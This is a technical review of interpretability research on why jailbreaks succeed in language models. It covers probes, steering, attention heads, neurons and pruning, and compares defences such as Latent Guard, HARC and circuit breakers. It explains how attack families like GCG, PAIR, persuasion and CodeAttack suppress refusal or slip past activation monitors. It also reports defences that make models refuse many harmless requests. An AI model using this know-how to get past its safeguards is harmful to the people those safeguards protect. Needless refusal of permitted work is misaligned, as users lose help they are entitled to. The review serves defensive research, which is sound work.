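Ministral was the exception, and Kirch and colleagues point out that it lacks explicit safety training. It also answered far more of the attacks, so its probes had more successes to train on. But the number of successes can't be the whole explanation, because attacks worked more often on Qwen2.5 than on either Llama model, yet Qwen2.5's probes transferred worst.

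In the 2024 version, the linear probe's accuracy on Gemma fell from 93% on known methods to an average of 64% on held-out ones, and the MLP probe's accuracy fell from 87% to 59%. Accuracy was below 50% on some held-out methods.

### What accuracy below chance means

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the held-out attacks succeed. The probe predicts success for a share $t$ of those successes and, wrongly, for a share $f$ of the failures. Its accuracy is

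$$\mathrm{accuracy} = \pi t + (1-\pi)(1-f).$$

With equal numbers of successes and failures, accuracy becomes $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t-f)$, which is below 50% only if the probe predicts success more often for failures than for successes. In that case, the cue it learned to associate with success is associated with failure in the new family. For example, longer prompts might succeed more often in the training families but less often in the new one.

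This reading is appropriate for the 2024 results because their test sets were balanced. The test sets were also small, and the GCG set had only 62 prompts, so a score within about 13 points of 50% could easily be due to chance.

The 2025 test sets were apparently not balanced. Most contain 300 prompts, which is every attempt with one method. In Llama-3.2 3B, the best method worked 14% of the time, so a set of 300 attempts would contain at most 42 successes. A probe that always predicted failure would be at least 86% accurate on such a set, and one that always predicted success would be at most 14% accurate, though neither can tell successful attempts from failed ones. A low score may therefore mean only that the new format pushed nearly all the prompts to one side of the probe's threshold. AUROC would be a better measure because it depends on how the probe ranks the prompts, not on its threshold.

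### Steering with the probes

To test whether the probes had found features that affect the answer, Kirch and colleagues used them to edit activations while the models responded to plain harmful requests. With the linear probe, they added or subtracted its weight vector. An MLP probe has no single direction, so they adjusted the activations in repeated small steps, each in the direction that most changed the probe's prediction:

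$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from its target and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They selected settings that largely preserved the models' scores on MMLU. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Edit | Five models, 2025 | Gemma, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 17% |
| Towards success, MLP probe | 41.0% | 74% |
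| Towards success, linear probe | 27.8% | 26% |
| Towards success, transformer probe | 24.4% | – |
| Towards failure, linear probe | 15.2% | 12% |
| Towards failure, transformer probe | 12.8% | – |
| Towards failure, MLP probe | 4.8% | 6% |

The MLP probe had the largest effect in both directions. It also transferred slightly better than the linear probe when trained on one layer and tested on another. The researchers conclude from this that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear, meaning no single direction captures them.

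The experiments support a weaker conclusion. The MLP edit adapts to each activation over many steps, while the linear edit adds the same vector everywhere, so the MLP edit might be stronger even if the underlying feature were linear. The transformer probe, which is also non-linear, increased harmful answers less than the linear probe did. The advantage in transfer between layers was only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points of average accuracy. The linear probe did better than the MLP probe on held-out methods in three of the five models and in the 2024 study of Gemma.

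The comparison also doesn't include a random edit of equal size, so part of each effect could come from disrupting the model. Because the researchers tested the edits on plain requests, the results don't show whether an edit learned from some families would stop an attack from another.

### Does poor transfer show distinct mechanisms?

Kirch and colleagues infer from the poor transfer that different methods exploit distinct features. They add that this does not rule out a universal feature, which they define as one simple enough for current probes to detect. These probes could easily miss a common feature, because recognising the attack method improved their accuracy on the training data.

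The 2024 results for Gemma show how much a probe could gain by recognising the jailbreak method. Five example dialogues worked on 83% of requests and a role-play prompt called AIM on 66%, while most methods worked on less than 10%. If the failures in the balanced data were a random sample, a rule that ignores the activations and predicts success only for the eight most successful methods would be right about 78% of the time. The probes did better than that, so they learned something more, but recognising the method would have given them most of their accuracy, and it would not help with a method they had never seen.

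The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have learned to predict the type of attack instead of its success. They argue that the MLP probe must have captured something relevant, because the MLP edits changed the models' behaviour. That is reasonable, but a probe can combine a relevant feature with cues about the type of attack, and those cues could make its predictions unreliable on a new type.

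Many methods also succeeded too rarely to show what distinguishes success from failure within a method. In Llama-3.2 3B, the median success rate was 2%, or about six successes in 300 attempts.

The labels may also be unstable. In the 2024 version, two methods worked on more than 60% of requests to Gemma, but in the 2025 version no method worked on more than 35%, although both versions used the same grader. A second grader mostly agreed about which methods worked best on which models (rank correlation 0.82), but a probe needs correct labels for individual attempts.

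The probes may also have missed a common feature. The difference between a model's output scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" comes from a weighted sum of the last layer's activations at the final token, just like a linear probe's output. So the same linear signal always shows, for every jailbreak family, which of these two words the model is more likely to begin with. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* uses the probabilities of the first word as a stand-in for whether the model will refuse, and reports that this works well.

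The first word of a response doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds, since a model can begin by agreeing and then say nothing useful. Averaging over all layers would also have diluted a signal that is clearest in the last layer. But if a probe fails to transfer even though a usable common signal exists, its failure is weak evidence that the families have nothing in common. Finding this signal would not have shown a shared cause either, because it reflects only the answer the model is about to give.

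### Later tests on unfamiliar prompts

Most later studies train probes to detect harmful requests rather than to predict jailbreak success, but they still show what probes tend to learn and how well that carries over to new prompts.

Two papers found that probes often rely on the source or wording of the prompts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well as probes on activations, and that the probes relied on trigger words and patterns typical of instructions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested whether probes for harm could also tell apart two collections of harmless text. A middle-layer probe scored an AUROC of 0.79 on this task, compared with 0.93 for separating harmful from harmless requests. An early-layer probe was better at telling the harmless collections apart (0.87) than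 at detecting harm (0.64). The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an attack that adapts to its target.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) has the largest test of this kind, with 29 datasets and about 168,000 prompts. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1 8B with one dataset left out at a time. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points across the left-out datasets, compared with about 1 point when they split the combined data at random. They conclude that the probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and the peculiarities of each dataset. Only seven of the datasets contained both classes, so accuracy on the others depends heavily on the threshold. Leaving out a dataset also may not leave out a jailbreak family, because two datasets can contain the same kinds of attack.

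Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks in the training data, then tested them on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound alarming.

| Model | Probe: plain harmful | Probe: jailbreaks | Probe: harmless | Sequence model: jailbreaks | Sequence model: harmless |
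|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The probe read only the final token of the prompt. When Doda applied the same probe to the tokens of the harmful request, it flagged every missed jailbreak in which the original request could be located. A larger probe at the final token didn't reliably do better, and in OLMo 3 it did worse. The failure therefore had more to do with which tokens the probe read than with its size.

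However, high scores in the middle of a prompt are poor evidence that the model detected harm, because every harmless XSTest prompt also contained at least one token that the probe flagged. Doda's sequence model avoids this problem by comparing the activations across the whole prompt with those of harmful and harmless prompts. Without training on any jailbreaks, it caught 89.8% to 94.5% of those the probe had missed, depending on the language model. But the jailbreak templates also make prompts longer, and Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work. Testing the sequence model on harmless requests in the same templates would show whether it detects the harm or just the template.

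Other detectors have had less demanding tests. Kadali and Papalexakis took their test prompts from the same collection as their training jailbreaks and left other attack families to future work. For a current commercial model, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that adversarial attacks got past every detector of offensive cyber requests more than 1% of the time, but this result doesn't separate new families from familiar ones.

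### Why steering can transfer when a probe fails

Ball and colleagues found that a steering vector learned from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the others. This is compatible with the failure of the probes. A steering vector has to change something the model uses, but it can also contain irrelevant parts, as long as the model ignores them. In a probe, those same parts change the prediction.

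Suppose an activation consists of a refusal signal $R$ and a format signal $F$, and the model refuses whenever $R$ is above 2, whatever $F$ is. In the training family, the successful prompts happen to have a high $F$. A probe therefore learns to predict success whenever $F - R$ is positive.

| Prompt | $R$ | $F$ | Model | Probe's score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training family, success | 1 | 3 | Answers | 2 | Success |
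| Training family, failure | 3 | 0 | Refuses | −3 | Failure |
| New family, success | 1 | 5 | Answers | 4 | Success |
| New family, failure | 3 | 5 | Refuses | 2 | Success |

The probe predicts success for every prompt in the new family, so its accuracy there equals the family's success rate. If the successes in the new family had an $F$ of 0 and the failures an $F$ of 4, the probe would get every prompt wrong. In both cases, $R$ alone would predict the outcome perfectly.

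Steering works despite the format signal. If a plain request has the state (4, 0), the jailbreak vector from the training family is (1, 3) − (4, 0) = (−3, 3). Subtracting this vector from a successful prompt in the new family gives (1, 5) − (−3, 3) = (4, 2). The refusal signal rises from 1 to 4, so the model refuses. The format signal $F$ also changes, but it doesn't affect the answer.

Ball and colleagues also tested their corrections only on attacks that had worked, so their tests didn't involve distinguishing successes from failures, which is the probe's whole task. That task becomes harder when families differ in the signals they leave intact. In *HARC*, for example, successful DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack prompts had different combinations of harm and refusal signals, so a probe trained on two of these families could easily misjudge the third.

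Experiments that copy activations between prompts also suggest that the outcome depends on a late step. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. Copying the attention outputs at the chat-template tokens from each successful attack into its failed counterpart made most of the failed attacks succeed. But these tokens come immediately before the answer, and all the successful attacks came from one family, so the result doesn't show whether different families share a cause.

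*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* covers more kinds of jailbreak. The researchers copied individual features from the plain request into the jailbreak prompt, one token at a time, until the model refused. In a Llama model, this took six changes on average. The most important changes were at the user's text in earlier layers and almost all at punctuation and chat-template tokens in later layers. This is consistent with the effects of different jailbreaks gathering at the same few tokens before the answer begins, though two jailbreaks could still change different features there.

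The reconciliation is untested because the two studies share only one model, Llama-3.2 3B. Only three of Ball and colleagues' attack types worked in that model, and their corrections transferred less well there than in most of their other models. A direct test would train a probe and a steering vector on the same families in the same model, then try both on a new family. If the probe ranked the new attempts correctly and only its threshold was wrong, the families would share a signal that measuring accuracy alone had missed.

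## Do different families act on the same attention heads, neurons and weights?

Steering vectors and probes work with a whole activation. Researchers can also study the attention heads, neurons and weights that produce it, and test whether different jailbreak families disturb the same ones. Two families may lower the same refusal signal through entirely different components, so a shared direction doesn't prove that they act on the same components.

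### How one direction combines many components

An attention head assigns a weight to each token it can see and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. An MLP neuron responds to a pattern in the current token's vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the strength of the response. If $O_h$ is the output of head $h$, and neuron $i$ adds its fixed vector $v_i$ with strength $m_i$, the two parts of a layer are

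$$\mathrm{Attn} = \sum_h O_h, \qquad \mathrm{MLP} = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the signal along the refusal direction is the sum of contributions from the token's starting vector and from all the heads and neurons in earlier layers. Suppose three heads supply the whole signal, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 4.

| Prompt | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Total |
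|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Attack A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attack B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both attacks halve the signal, so they would look the same when measured along the refusal direction. But they affect different heads, so a defence that protected head 1 would stop only attack A.

### Attention to the harmful request

The best evidence for a common pattern comes from Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*. They measured how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to the harmful request, just before the model writes its first word. For each head, they compared the request's share of attention with and without the jailbreak text around it:

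$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{share of attention on the request, with the jailbreak text}}{\text{share of attention on the request, alone}}.$$

A rate of 0.3 means that the head gives the request 30% of the attention it would otherwise receive.

The researchers ran GCG for 2,000 steps on 100 requests from AdvBench, using Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The attention rate fell in all four models. In Gemma, the median across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over the search.

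AutoDAN and many-shot prompts don't provide such a clear progression from failed to successful attacks, so the researchers started with finished jailbreaks and replaced between 12.5% and 100% of the text around the request with the placeholder "x". The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request received, a pattern they call universal.

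Longer prompts alone would produce some of this effect. A head's attention shares always add up to 1, so any added text takes attention from the rest. Let $A$ be the request's weight before the shares are scaled to add up to 1, $B$ the weight of the rest of the plain prompt, and $C$ the weight of the added text. If the added text leaves $A$ and $B$ unchanged, then

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{A/(A+B+C)}{A/(A+B)} = \frac{A+B}{A+B+C}.$$

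Adding text with as much weight as the whole plain prompt would cut the rate to 0.5, even if the text were a cooking recipe. A many-shot prompt can contain hundreds of examples, so it could cut the rate much further.

Length can't explain the fall during the GCG search, however, because the suffix had 60 tokens throughout. In Gemma, an unoptimised suffix of that length lowered the median rate from 1 to about 0.8, and optimisation lowered it by another 0.5. The placeholder test also keeps the length roughly constant, but a row of x's gives the model little to attend to, and a harmless story of the same length might draw as much attention as a jailbreak. Testing such stories, along with failed jailbreaks in the same format, would show whether the loss of attention is specific to successful attacks.

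The fall under GCG fits the earlier finding that an optimised suffix drew attention away from the harmful request, but it is less clear that losing attention causes the jailbreak. Hu and colleagues tested this on successful jailbreaks made with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompting. They sharpened attention within the prompt, which gives more attention to the tokens that already have the most. After sharpening, 28% of the jailbreaks still worked in Gemma, 47% in Llama, 53% in Qwen and 75% in Mistral. The researchers point out that sharpening could return attention to the request, so that the model refuses, or concentrate it on the jailbreak text, so that the model loses track of the request and gives no useful answer. Only the first would support their explanation.

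The measure also works only when the request appears as the same distinct block of text in both prompts. An encoding replaces that block, and persuasive rewriting may leave none of it intact. The pattern therefore covers only attacks that surround a request with other text, a narrower claim than "universal" suggests.

### Different attacks weaken different heads

An average over all heads can fall by the same amount in two attacks that affect different heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked at heads individually. They scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction $r$ at the last token:

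$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

To check that high-scoring heads matter, the researchers switched off the top-ranked heads for each of 50 harmful requests in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen2 7B. Switching off a moderate number made harmful answers much more common. In one example, with 50 of its 1,024 heads switched off, Llama-3 gave detailed instructions that it had previously refused to give. The ranking was fairly consistent across requests, and in Llama-2, several heads in layers 12 and 16 were among the top 50 for every request.

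Removing too many heads damaged the models in other ways. With 200 heads removed, Qwen responded to 46% of requests with a statement that it wasn't sure what the user meant.

The researchers then compared plain requests with four attacks on Llama-2: a variant of GCG, two versions of AutoDAN, and an adaptive attack that builds its prompts by random search. For each prompt, they added up the scores of the eight most influential heads. Every attack lowered the total, but they weakened different heads. For example, the adaptive attack almost completely bypassed one important head in layer 12 while raising the score of another in layer 16.

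This is what one would expect if the attacks act on different components before reaching a final common pathway. The differences are more striking because the attacks are closely related. All four use automated search, and two are versions of the same method. Handwritten role-play, persuasion and encodings might differ even more, but the study didn't include them. Other results are consistent with this. The attacks in *JailbreakLens* had different effects on the refusal and agreement heads, and the scenario and closing instructions of a single role-play prompt acted at partly separate sites.

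The score uses the absolute value of the head's output along the refusal direction, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal scores as highly as one that pushes strongly towards it. If two heads contribute 3 and −2, their scores add up to 5, although their net contribution to refusal is 1. The higher score in layer 16 could therefore mean that the head was pushing towards refusal during the adaptive attack or against it. The selection problem described earlier also makes lower totals likely in successful attacks.

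Huang and colleagues also tried to spread refusal across more heads. They fine-tuned the models on safe responses to 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half the heads. Harmful answers became much rarer under all four attacks. In Llama-2, for example, the rate under the GCG variant fell from 80% to zero. The drop fits the idea that the attacks exploited the models' reliance on a few heads. But the comparison was with the original models, so fine-tuning on the same examples without switching off heads might have produced some of the improvement.

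### Neurons and rewritten requests

A case study in *NeuroBreak* suggests that some attacks, but not all, succeed or fail through the same neurons. The paper presents a visual tool for inspecting neurons and switching them off. The tool ranks neurons by their estimated importance when the model responds safely to jailbreak prompts, and keeps the top-ranked ones except those that also rank highly on ordinary tasks.

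One security researcher used the tool to study Llama-3 8B, with 100 prompts for each of five attacks. Switching off the neurons the tool had identified for AutoDAN also made the model much less resistant to handwritten jailbreaks and GPTFuzz, but its resistance to TAP fell far less. The researcher's explanation was that the other three methods put a template in front of the original request, whereas TAP rewrites the request itself. The activations fit this explanation, since the three template attacks followed similar paths through the layers and TAP followed a different one.

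This result comes from one person using one tool on one model in a session of 60 to 90 minutes. The shared route also may not span different families. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz both work by varying handwritten jailbreaks, so all three could count as one family under the definition used here.

Switching off neurons shows that the model needs some of the same neurons to resist all three template attacks, but successful attacks may not work by disabling them.

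The same researcher found neurons that opposed harmful content in attacks the model resisted but promoted it in the most harmful successful attacks. Fine-tuning that emphasised these neurons and others linked to them improved resistance to all five attacks. However, the fine-tuning examples also came from all five attacks, so the improvement is weak evidence about whether the attacks share a mechanism.

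### Weights that produce harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) examines which of the model's weights a jailbreak needs to produce the harmful answer after it has defeated refusal. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and pruning means setting some of them to zero.

To find the relevant weights, the researchers first disabled refusal in each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. They then scored every weight $W$ by

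$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request}).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score means the weight helps the model produce the answer. The researchers pruned the weights with the most negative scores but kept any that were also important for ordinary tasks. This removed only about 5 to 10 of every million parameters.

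They tested the pruned models on new harmful requests, and an automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and usefulness. The table shows average scores before and after pruning, not attack success rates.

| Attack | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| GCG | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
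| Many-shot, 256 examples | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Llama has no Base64 result because it couldn't decode the requests. GCG made the Qwen models comply, but their answers were on unrelated subjects, so the researchers didn't test GCG on the pruned versions.

Pruning reduced the score in every case, though not equally. Base64 was already a weak attack. In the 14B Qwen model, 21% of answers scored above 0.3 before pruning and 2% did afterwards. Many-shot prompting remained fairly effective on Llama. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original, at 0.245 against 0.218.

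Two control experiments suggest that the choice of weights matters. Pruning random weights of similar size in the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers, but less than pruning the top-ranked ones.

### What pruning cost

The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen model. The largest losses were in following instructions.

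The side effects were much larger for harmless questions close to subjects the models had learned to refuse. On ordinary questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14B model now began its answer with an apology in 73.0% of cases and the 32B model in 45.9%.

The researchers also argue that pruning leaves the model's understanding of harm largely intact. The two models they tested on this, Llama and the 14B Qwen, refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, but could still give reasonable explanations when the researchers supplied the first words of the answer. However, pruning did change Llama's judgement, raising the share of harmless requests it labelled as harmful from 2% to 32%.

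### Refusal or the ability to answer?

The extra refusals make the jailbreak results harder to interpret. An attack could fail on a pruned model because the model can no longer write the harmful answer, or because it refuses more readily. The table above can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers therefore removed the model's refusal mechanism as well and wrote the first words of a harmful answer for it. The best pruning settings still reduced the harmfulness score by 82% to 95% on the requests used to choose those settings, and they lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by no more than 5 points. The pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer. This is good evidence that pruning damaged something beyond refusal.

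The effect was weaker in a later test with the final settings. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 under the same combined attack, and the pruned 32B Qwen model still scored 0.46. The weights are therefore important for producing harmful answers, but the models keep some of that ability without them.

This separation also depends on the model's training. In a version of Mistral 7B without explicit safety training, pruning reduced the score under the combined attack by only 12% at the same limit on lost accuracy. In OLMo 3 7B, the reduction rose from 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches from example answers, to 83.1% after a further stage that trained the model to prefer some answers over others. A common step in producing harmful text may therefore be specific to safety-trained models.

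### Harm types and attack families

The paper claims that different types of harmful request, such as those for malware, hate speech and physical violence, share a mechanism. It doesn't make this claim about attack families, which are methods of getting the model to answer such requests. The researchers identified weights using one type of harm and tested the pruned model on another, removing any requests that belonged to both. Pruning weights identified from malware requests, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. These tests all used the same combined attack, so they provide no evidence about whether attack families share a mechanism.

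The tests with Base64, GCG and other jailbreaks do compare families, and they are a fair test on unfamiliar attacks because the researchers chose the weights without using any of these jailbreaks. But one would expect success across families even if each family defeated refusal in a different way, because every attack needs the model to write a harmful answer, and damaging that ability would weaken them all.

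The common step in the pruning study therefore comes after refusal has failed. The study suggests that compliance with harmful requests relies partly on the same weights across attacks, which adds some substance to the weakest of the three claims, that all successful jailbreaks end in compliance. It doesn't show that the attacks share a cause, or that they pass through one step that decides whether the model refuses.

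The same researchers found a more promising location for such a deciding step. They looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning could disable refusal as effectively as pruning the whole model. It was five to seven layers long in each model, or 11% to 16% of the total. No similarly small group of layers accounted for producing harmful answers. In Llama, half the layers were enough only when the researchers chose them carefully, and in the Qwen models no run of half the layers was enough.

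In Llama-3.1 8B, the refusal layers were 11 to 15, which nearly match the sites that Chowdhury and colleagues found for role-play in the same model. These layers are therefore a reasonable place to look for a final step that all jailbreak families share. But the search disabled refusal by deleting weights, so it doesn't show where any jailbreak acts. To find out, researchers could copy these layers' outputs from plain requests into successful jailbreaks from several families and check whether the model refuses all of them.

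## Could one defence cover many families?

If the effects of all jailbreaks pass through one late step, a developer could protect that step and weaken every family at once. If families have separate early causes, a defence that acts early would need to address each one. Researchers have built defences that act at several points in the model, and most cover some families well and others badly.

### What each account predicts

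In the two-number example, a detector that measures harm recognition catches the role-play request but misses the encoded one. Measuring refusal instead would not help with either, because the refusal signal is also low for harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe.

The final common pathway is therefore a good place to intervene, but attacks are hard to detect there, so the defence needs another way to tell which requests are harmful. A developer could link the pathway to a harm signal from elsewhere in the model, or train the model to make the pathway harder to disturb. Neither helps much if the jailbreak has also removed the harm signal, unless that signal returns during the answer.

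Separate early causes would require several detectors, and their false alarms accumulate. If each of $k$ detectors independently flags a share $f$ of harmless requests, together they flag

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

Six detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would flag about 26% of harmless requests if their errors were independent. Coverage figures therefore mean little unless they are reported with the defence's effect on harmless requests.

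### Reading harm recognition

Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness score to build a detector called Latent Guard. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and it doesn't need a second model because the model under attack already computes the activations.

The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of successful jailbreaks that Llama Guard 3 flagged, followed by the share that Latent Guard flagged.

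| Model under attack | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% / 100% | 76.0% / 100% | 0% / 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.2% / 91.0% | 50.0% / 100% | 6.8% / 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 97.8% / 100% | 91.4% / 53.5% | 17.8% / 75.0% |

Latent Guard is weaker on persuasive prompts because it relies on the model's internal representation of harm. If a persuasive rewrite causes the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, Latent Guard misclassifies it too. It still caught far more of these prompts than Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, so the model's activations contain information about harm that Llama Guard 3 missed.

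Latent Guard also correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, compared with 50.0% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3. But the comparison included no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, so Latent Guard may have caught some template attacks by recognising the template rather than the harm. It also missed about 40% of the plain harmful requests that Llama-3 had accepted and 45% of those that Qwen2 had accepted, so reading a model's internal recognition of harm can fail even without a jailbreak.

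### Linking harm recognition to refusal

*HARC*, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, trains the model so that both signals are active on harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the last instruction token's activation and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the last post-instruction token's activation and the refusal direction. The training losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

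$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $m = 0.5$. If a harmful prompt has a similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness direction and 0.1 with the refusal direction, its loss is 0 + 0.4. Training then pushes up only the refusal signal.

Training on the prompt alone may not be enough for attacks such as CodeAttack, where the harm signal appears only during the answer. The researchers therefore applied the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. They also added two loss terms, one to train the model to write refusals and one to penalise changes to its answers to harmless requests.

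The model can satisfy each term of the loss separately, so the loss doesn't require one signal to cause the other, despite the method's name. The two directions did become more alike in the trained layers, which is some evidence of a link.

The researchers tested four attacks on 100 requests each. The attack success rates they report are average grades. A judge model graded each answer from 1 (declines) to 5 (fully complies), and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1. If every answer got a 2, meaning a warning or general information, the reported rate would be 0.25 even though no attack had worked.

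By this measure, the average fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen2.5 7B, reductions by factors of 4.67 and 4.75. The table gives the scores for each attack, with Llama first and Qwen second. The last column shows refusals of XSTest requests that sound alarming but are harmless.

| Defence | PAIR | Persuasion | DeepInception | CodeAttack | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
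| None | 0.470 / 0.748 | 0.655 / 0.728 | 0.245 / 0.637 | 0.350 / 0.417 | 10.9% / 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.047 / 0.157 | 0.037 / 0.275 | 0.090 / 0.090 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 23.9% / 33.9% |
| Preference training | 0.035 / 0.345 | 0.040 / 0.397 | 0.035 / 0.157 | 0.157 / 0.397 | 48.8% / 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.117 / 0.515 | 0.035 / 0.483 | 0.052 / 0.647 | 0.277 / 0.392 | 11.3% / 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.013 / 0.032 | 0.003 / 0.015 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.295 / 0.025 | 87.8% / 100% |
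| CAST | 0.373 / 0.695 | 0.488 / 0.688 | 0.215 / 0.570 | 0.343 / 0.402 | 28.3% / 12.6% |
| Coupling | 0.060 / 0.140 | 0.010 / 0.040 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.290 / 0.340 | 3.5% / 2.6% |

Preference training teaches the model to favour safe answers over unsafe ones. RepBend trains the model to change its activations on unsafe prompts, and CAST adds a refusal vector to the activations when they meet a set condition.

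Coupling nearly eliminated three of the attacks on Llama. On one test of harmless requests, it reduced refusals in both Llama and Qwen. On a second, CoCoNot, refusals rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen.

CodeAttack remained much more effective than the others. The researchers argue that its activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which leaves the loss with almost no gradient to work with. But the gradient of a cosine similarity has length

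$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \cos(h,v)}{\partial h} \right\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(h,v)}}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which is largest when $h$ and $v$ are perpendicular. If the training data had included such prompts, the loss would have pushed hard on them. A likelier explanation is that the data contained little like CodeAttack, and that what the model learned from other harmful requests did not carry over to code. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

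Much of the improvement also came from ordinary refusal training. The researchers compared versions of their method on three of the attacks, leaving out DeepInception. On Llama, the refusal examples and the penalty for changing harmless answers lowered the average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding coupling lowered it to 0.120. On Qwen, the same steps lowered it from 0.631 to 0.400 and then to 0.173. Coupling accounts for about 30% of the total reduction on Llama and about half on Qwen.

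The same comparison gives little support for training on the answer as well as the prompt. Coupling on the prompt alone gave the same average as the full method on Llama and a lower average on Qwen, at 0.147. In both models, the full method was also slightly worse against CodeAttack than coupling on either the prompt or the answer alone. Its main advantage was that Qwen refused 2.6% of harmless requests, compared with 5.7% for the prompt-only version and 10.4% for the answer-only version. With 100 requests per attack, some of these differences may be noise.

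The pattern across attacks was similar in larger models. In Llama-3.1 70B, scores for the other three attacks fell below 0.01, while the CodeAttack score fell from 0.688 to 0.242. In Qwen2.5 72B, the CodeAttack score fell only from 0.632 to 0.438, and refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

The four attacks tested also cover fewer than four families, because PAIR and persuasion both rewrite the request in ordinary language. The researchers measured activations on DAN prompts before and after training but didn't report how often DAN attacks worked. That success rate would have been useful because DAN was the attack that most clearly suppressed refusal while leaving harm recognition in place.

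### Disrupting harmful states

Circuit-breaker training redirects the activations associated with harmful output so that the model can't continue a harmful answer. Like the pruning described earlier, this could in principle work regardless of how the attack got past refusal.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers on Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. The settings were chosen using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench, so standard attacks such as GCG and PAIR may not have been strictly held-out families in the paper's tests.

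The figures in the table above come from versions that *HARC*'s researchers retrained. On Llama, circuit breakers worked well against persuasion and DeepInception but much less well against CodeAttack, possibly because the model represents a harmful answer in code differently from one in plain language. The harm signal was also weaker during CodeAttack answers than during the others. On Qwen, circuit breakers barely affected CodeAttack or DeepInception, but the researchers struggled to find settings that worked for this model, so the result may be weak evidence about the method itself.

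Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to behave safely anyway. *HARC* doesn't include this method in its comparison. Evidence from commercial systems is also limited, because the results for Google's Gemini probes don't separate new attack families from familiar ones.

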